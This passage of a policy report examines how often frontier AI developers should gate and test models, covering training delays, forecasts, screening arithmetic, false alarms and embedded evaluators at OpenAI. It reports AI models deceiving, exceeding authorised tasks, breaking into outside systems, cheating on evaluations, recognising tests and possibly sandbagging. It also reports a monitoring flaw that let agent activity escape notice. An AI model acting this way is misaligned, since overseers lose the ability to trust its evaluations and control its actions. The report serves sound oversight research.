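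The effect of the delay will be hard to isolate because Anthropic made other changes at the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. If the next model is a smaller step than expected, the loss of those staff could be the reason. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. If the next step the public sees is unusually large, that pause could explain it, even if capability growth inside the company had slowed.

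Developers can also continue post-training while pretraining is delayed. A LessWrong reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved the computation to post-training, as it would in a normal cycle. Another reader doubted that Anthropic would risk such a public deception, since an employee would probably expose it. Records of how the company used its chips from November to January could show whether this happened.

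### What forecasters expect from a delay or a wait

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the six-week training delay into its model of AI progress. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so nearly all of the lost time is made up later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

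That result supports the argument that progress accumulates during a pause, at least when only one run waits and research continues. But it is a forecast of when abilities arrive, and the same date could follow from one large step between models or several small ones. A delay of two or three days in dangerous capabilities also doesn't measure the benefit of six extra weeks of security work, which was Amodei's main reason for waiting.

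Amodei has also proposed a different kind of delay, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, between training a much stronger model and using it to improve later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for capabilities research.

This could slow growth itself if the newest models do much of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

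| Wait after each new model | Modelled delay until full automation of AI research | Until automation of nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland made the estimates for automation, and Gould and Bostock (2026) made those for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the best model that had completed its wait, which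 would be only slightly weaker than the newest.

In these forecasts, a short wait repeated for every model delays progress more than a single six-week postponement. Its effect on the size of steps depends on whether developers can run several waits at once. Suppose a company submits a checkpoint every week and each waits 14 days. After the first two weeks, staff get a new 14-day-old model every week, so the steps are no larger than they would be without the wait. If the company had to stop training during each wait, it would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints and make more progress between them.

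*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting internal use while letting training continue. A developer would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising later to 90. Blocking the next stage of training instead would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints and let algorithmic improvements build up for later use.

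The proposal would cover a new family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small gains would therefore add up, as they did under Anthropic's former compute trigger. The wait would leave time for tests before staff rely on a model, but developers could keep improving its successors in the meantime. At 14 points a year, a 60-day wait allows another 2.3 points of growth, which testers would miss unless they also examined the newer checkpoints.

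### Limiting the step or the rate of growth

Developers could instead agree in advance how large a step they may take. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not go past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Closely spaced limits would restrict the size of each pretraining step, but a single limit kept for years could lead to a large step once developers lifted it.

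Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be useful alongside other measures.

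They prefer proposals that reduce the computation companies spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computation, with independent auditors checking compliance. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. The spare chips could serve customers or support safety research.

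In the gate-cost model, such a cap lowers the growth rate, g. Halving g makes the lowest-cost interval between gates about 1.4 times as long but shrinks each step by about 30%, so there would be less new capability to examine at each gate. The benefit would last only as long as the cap, because chips moved to other work could still be used for a large training run afterwards.

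## Whether infrequent gates still reduce risk, and what more frequent testing adds

A developer that tests a model thoroughly only before release can still keep a dangerous one from the public. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can address this risk close to release. Testing before release is early enough for this kind of misuse, even if the last test was a year ago.

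### What a thorough gate can find

The most realistic tests are too expensive to run often. Testers act out a large part of an attack in what the Forum calls a threat simulation. They might give biology novices a series of technical tasks, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum warns that such studies may not be feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically to estimate the overall risk from models of a given kind. A developer that had to test everything monthly would probably use automated questions instead.

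A slower test also leaves time to interpret the result. In June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published an evaluation of it. OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without guardrails. METR classed some of the model's attempts at the tasks as cheating. According to eWeek (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An automated monthly test would have recorded whichever figure its scoring rule produced, although the difference between them equals about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

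Outside experts can also improve a gate. In its work on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum says they bring independence and specialised skills, and are particularly valuable when a model is near a danger threshold. They may also know things a company doesn't, especially in classified fields. This is a reason to concentrate scarce outside testers on a few important decisions. But their independence has limits. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

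Finally, someone must have the authority to stop a model's development or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who decide whether to delay a model are therefore the ones who would bear the commercial cost.

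### Releases that developers stopped or restricted

Gates have changed several decisions in 2026. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and acknowledged that month that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

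In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, but it was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking, and that rating required stronger safeguards than its predecessors had.

These cases show that a gate can keep a model, or its most dangerous uses, from the public, but not how many dangerous models gates let through, because no one announces it when a gate wrongly passes a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without noticing that an early checkpoint had broken into outside systems the month before.

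Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company did everything its own rules required. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that with the Astra models OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model. Even if OpenAI carried out the assessments, the public cannot judge how thorough the gate was without seeing them.

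### Days instead of weeks

The argument for rare gates depends on testers having time to be thorough. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model and reach the limit before they can finish large evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also concludes that outside evaluators, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

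Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Evaluators who depend on a company for access have to stay on good terms with it, which makes it hard for them to demand two more weeks of testing, so a developer's safety testing can end up both infrequent and rushed.

### How often against how well

A simple calculation shows when frequent, weaker tests beat rare, stronger ones. Suppose a danger appears at a random moment and then persists. The developer tests every T months, and each test finds the danger with probability p, independently of the other tests. The wait until the next test averages T/2. On average, (1 − p)/p tests miss the danger before one finds it, and each miss adds T months, so

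average delay = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

The probabilities in this table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Schedule | Assumed p | Average delay | Chance of still missing the danger after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test every six months | 0.9 | 3.7 months | 10% |
| Hurried test every six months | 0.5 | 9 months | 50% |
| Screening test every month | 0.4 | 2 months | 5% |
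| Weak screening test every month | 0.1 | 9.5 months | 53% |

Monthly screening finds the danger sooner than the thorough six-monthly test if p is above about 0.24. Analysing the results adds further delay, as in the overshoot formula, and usually more for a thorough test than for an automated one.

The average delay in finding a danger matters most when a model can do harm inside the company. If a danger would cause harm only after public release, the chance of finding it before release matters more. One release test with p = 0.9 finds nine dangers in ten, even those that appeared the week before. Monthly screening with p = 0.4 needs five tests to do better, since four find 87% and five find 92%. A danger that appears in the last weeks of post-training may get only one screening test, which would miss it 60% of the time. On these assumptions, the release test protects better against public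 misuse, and monthly tests protect better against harm the model might do before release.

### Dangers that repetition never finds

The calculation overstates the benefit of frequent testing because it treats each test as an independent chance to catch a danger. A test that missed a danger last month may miss it again this month for the same reason.

Suppose the screening test cannot detect 30% of dangers and has a 57% chance of detecting each of the others. One test still finds 40% of dangers overall, as before. But six tests find only 70%, where independent tests would have found 95%, and further repetition adds almost nothing. The average delay becomes infinite because the developer never finds some dangers.

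The developer could add a thorough test every six months that finds either kind of danger with probability 0.9. Screening then finds the visible dangers after little more than a month on average, and the thorough test finds the others after 3.7 months. The overall average is at most two months, about as fast as screening appeared to be when every test was independent, and the developer can now find both kinds of danger.

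Real tests have such blind spots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), cites a reward-seeking Anthropic model known as "Hacker-Opus". The model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment. Running the same evaluations every week would probably not have revealed what this new scenario did.

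A deceptive model that recognises a test can hide its behaviour whether the test is thorough or not, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Recognising tests can also make p fall during training. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated 2% of the time early in reinforcement learning and over 20% later. For a deceptive model, the test just before release could therefore be the least reliable of the series, however much effort went into it.

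### The cost of testing often

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm in six months is 5% with a single test, about 26% with monthly tests, and 74% with weekly tests.

If real dangers are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one six-month period in twenty contains a real danger. Monthly tests would raise a false alarm in about five of the other nineteen. A developer could keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per six-month period by lowering each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. Without a better test, the developer would have to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and would then miss more real dangers.

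The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. If every alarm halts training, a company will soon want fewer tests or a higher threshold for raising an alarm. If an alarm only leads to closer study of the model, monthly testing causes an average of 0.3 unnecessary studies every six months, which seems tolerable.

Frequent testing also gives developers more opportunities to tune models to the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Even without training on the test, a developer can get a misleading pass by trying again. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time. A developer that submits six equally dangerous versions and releases the first to pass has a 47% chance of getting one through, compared with 10% for a single attempt. Evaluators can limit this by reserving some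 tests for the release gate and by treating a failure as evidence about later versions of the same model.

Good reserve tests are expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of computing power to run the test. The benchmark would lose much of its value if the flaws became known, which is another reason to use it sparingly.

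Skilled people are also scarce. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations can carry out deep assessments, and that those taking on more work inside companies may have to move staff away from pre-release tests. More scrutiny early in development could therefore mean less before release, at least until the field grows. Apollo Research sees external assessments of training runs as a partial answer, because one team of specialists could use its research at several developers. This would work only if such assessments became normal practice.

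### Cheap tests that call for thorough ones

Developers can avoid much of this burden by running quick tests often and saving thorough ones for models that need them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers track a few "leading indicators" during training, such as benchmark scores. If these rise roughly as expected, the model follows the standard testing timetable. A large jump in a risky area may call for an immediate investigation and, if that confirms the concern, tighter security or access limits before staff use the model. An unexpectedly low score can also be a warning, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

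The Forum's indicators concern training, but models can also gain abilities afterwards, and a gate tied only to new models would miss these gains. AISI describes a testing schedule with triggers throughout a model's life. One trigger is a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks. Another is a significant change to the finished system, such as adding web search, a longer context window or an option for customers to fine-tune it. AISI would also test again when outsiders find ways to get more from a model, for example by releasing new software for running AI agents.

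A scheme that runs thorough tests only when a screening test raises an alarm has the same blind spots as the screening test. In the example above, the 30% of dangers that screening can't detect would never trigger a thorough test. Developers therefore need to run some thorough tests on a fixed schedule, including on models whose screening results look unremarkable.

A slow test need not delay all use of a model. The Forum suggests that developers could first put in place safeguards strong enough for any plausible result, then let a limited group use the model while they finish the detailed assessment. This works only if developers have correctly judged which results are plausible.

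Staged reviews instead match each check to the harm that becomes possible next. In OpenAI's November 2026 description of its process, containment comes first, during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring come with internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale comes with external deployment. A company can therefore postpone its most elaborate misuse trials until it plans to offer the model to outsiders. But it still needs to measure capability early, because the strength of the containment should depend on what the model can do.

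### Safety cases before training continues

Most gates let a model proceed unless testers find a problem. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue from evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubted that AI developers could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

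Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' attempts to align and control it.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
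- Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

A test of the finished model can support the second claim and part of the fourth. The other claims need records from training and internal use, which a developer can't reconstruct in the week before a release. Requiring such a case forces a company to gather evidence continuously, even if the rules set no interval between tests. The evidence can still be weak if the company's monitors missed some training runs, because it then can't claim with much confidence that nothing went wrong in them. OpenAI learned this when it reviewed its monitoring coverage after the July attack.

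### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outsiders can check claims like these only if they can see the records. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work within the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

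In an early pilot of inside access in March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring and found that changing one software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitoring system ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without inside knowledge. Running more capability tests on the model would not have found it, because the fault was in the company's own software.

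Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to schedule such work. A review of fixed length is easy to plan but may end before the evaluators have followed up on their findings. Regular reviews allow comparisons over time, though a predictable date lets a company tidy up first. Reviews triggered by events depend on the company to report those events. Surprise inspections give a better picture of ordinary conditions but are hard to arrange where visitors need vetting, supervision and secure computers.

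Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to stay at companies permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and investigate serious incidents or major changes as they happen. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Until companies can support a permanent presence, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra reviews after important events, but they consider these clearly inferior.

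Even three months is a long time at the present pace, since Epoch AI's index rises about 3.5 points in that period. Reports also take time to prepare. The assessment window for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* closed on 16 March, and METR published the report in May. Evaluators who remain inside the company can at least warn it without waiting for the next report.

The GovAI proposal focuses on the risks of internal use, such as poor monitoring, excessive permissions for AI agents and misalignment. Charnock and colleagues still consider pre-release testing important, but think evaluators can do most of it without being embedded. Their proposal would cover the periods between gates rather than replace the gates.

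Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may lose some of their independence. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company should periodically review the findings, and that evaluators should keep editorial control of their reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific safety claims and reporting the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

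### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements from the evaluators' side.

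| Organisation | What it will examine | Scale or access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers during training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | Six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models |
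| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's part comes closest to examining what happens between gates, because METR can compare checkpoints from a frontier run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But it covers only one run and concerns alignment rather than dangerous capabilities. None of these terms amounts to the permanent presence that GovAI recommends. Apollo's four months are about as long as METR's time horizon has recently taken to double.

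Publication rules limit what the public will learn. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its public findings will therefore cover only models that have already passed the release gate. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted version of the findings. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

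OpenAI also controls much of the access. It approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce is taking no payment, which removes one source of pressure, and will report which requests OpenAI declined. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it also makes the public wait longer for the findings.

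In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

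OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 to follow its pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, and sees Goodfire's role as closer to contract work than independent scrutiny.

Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the board's safety committee. The terms it has published give it no power to stop a training run or a release.
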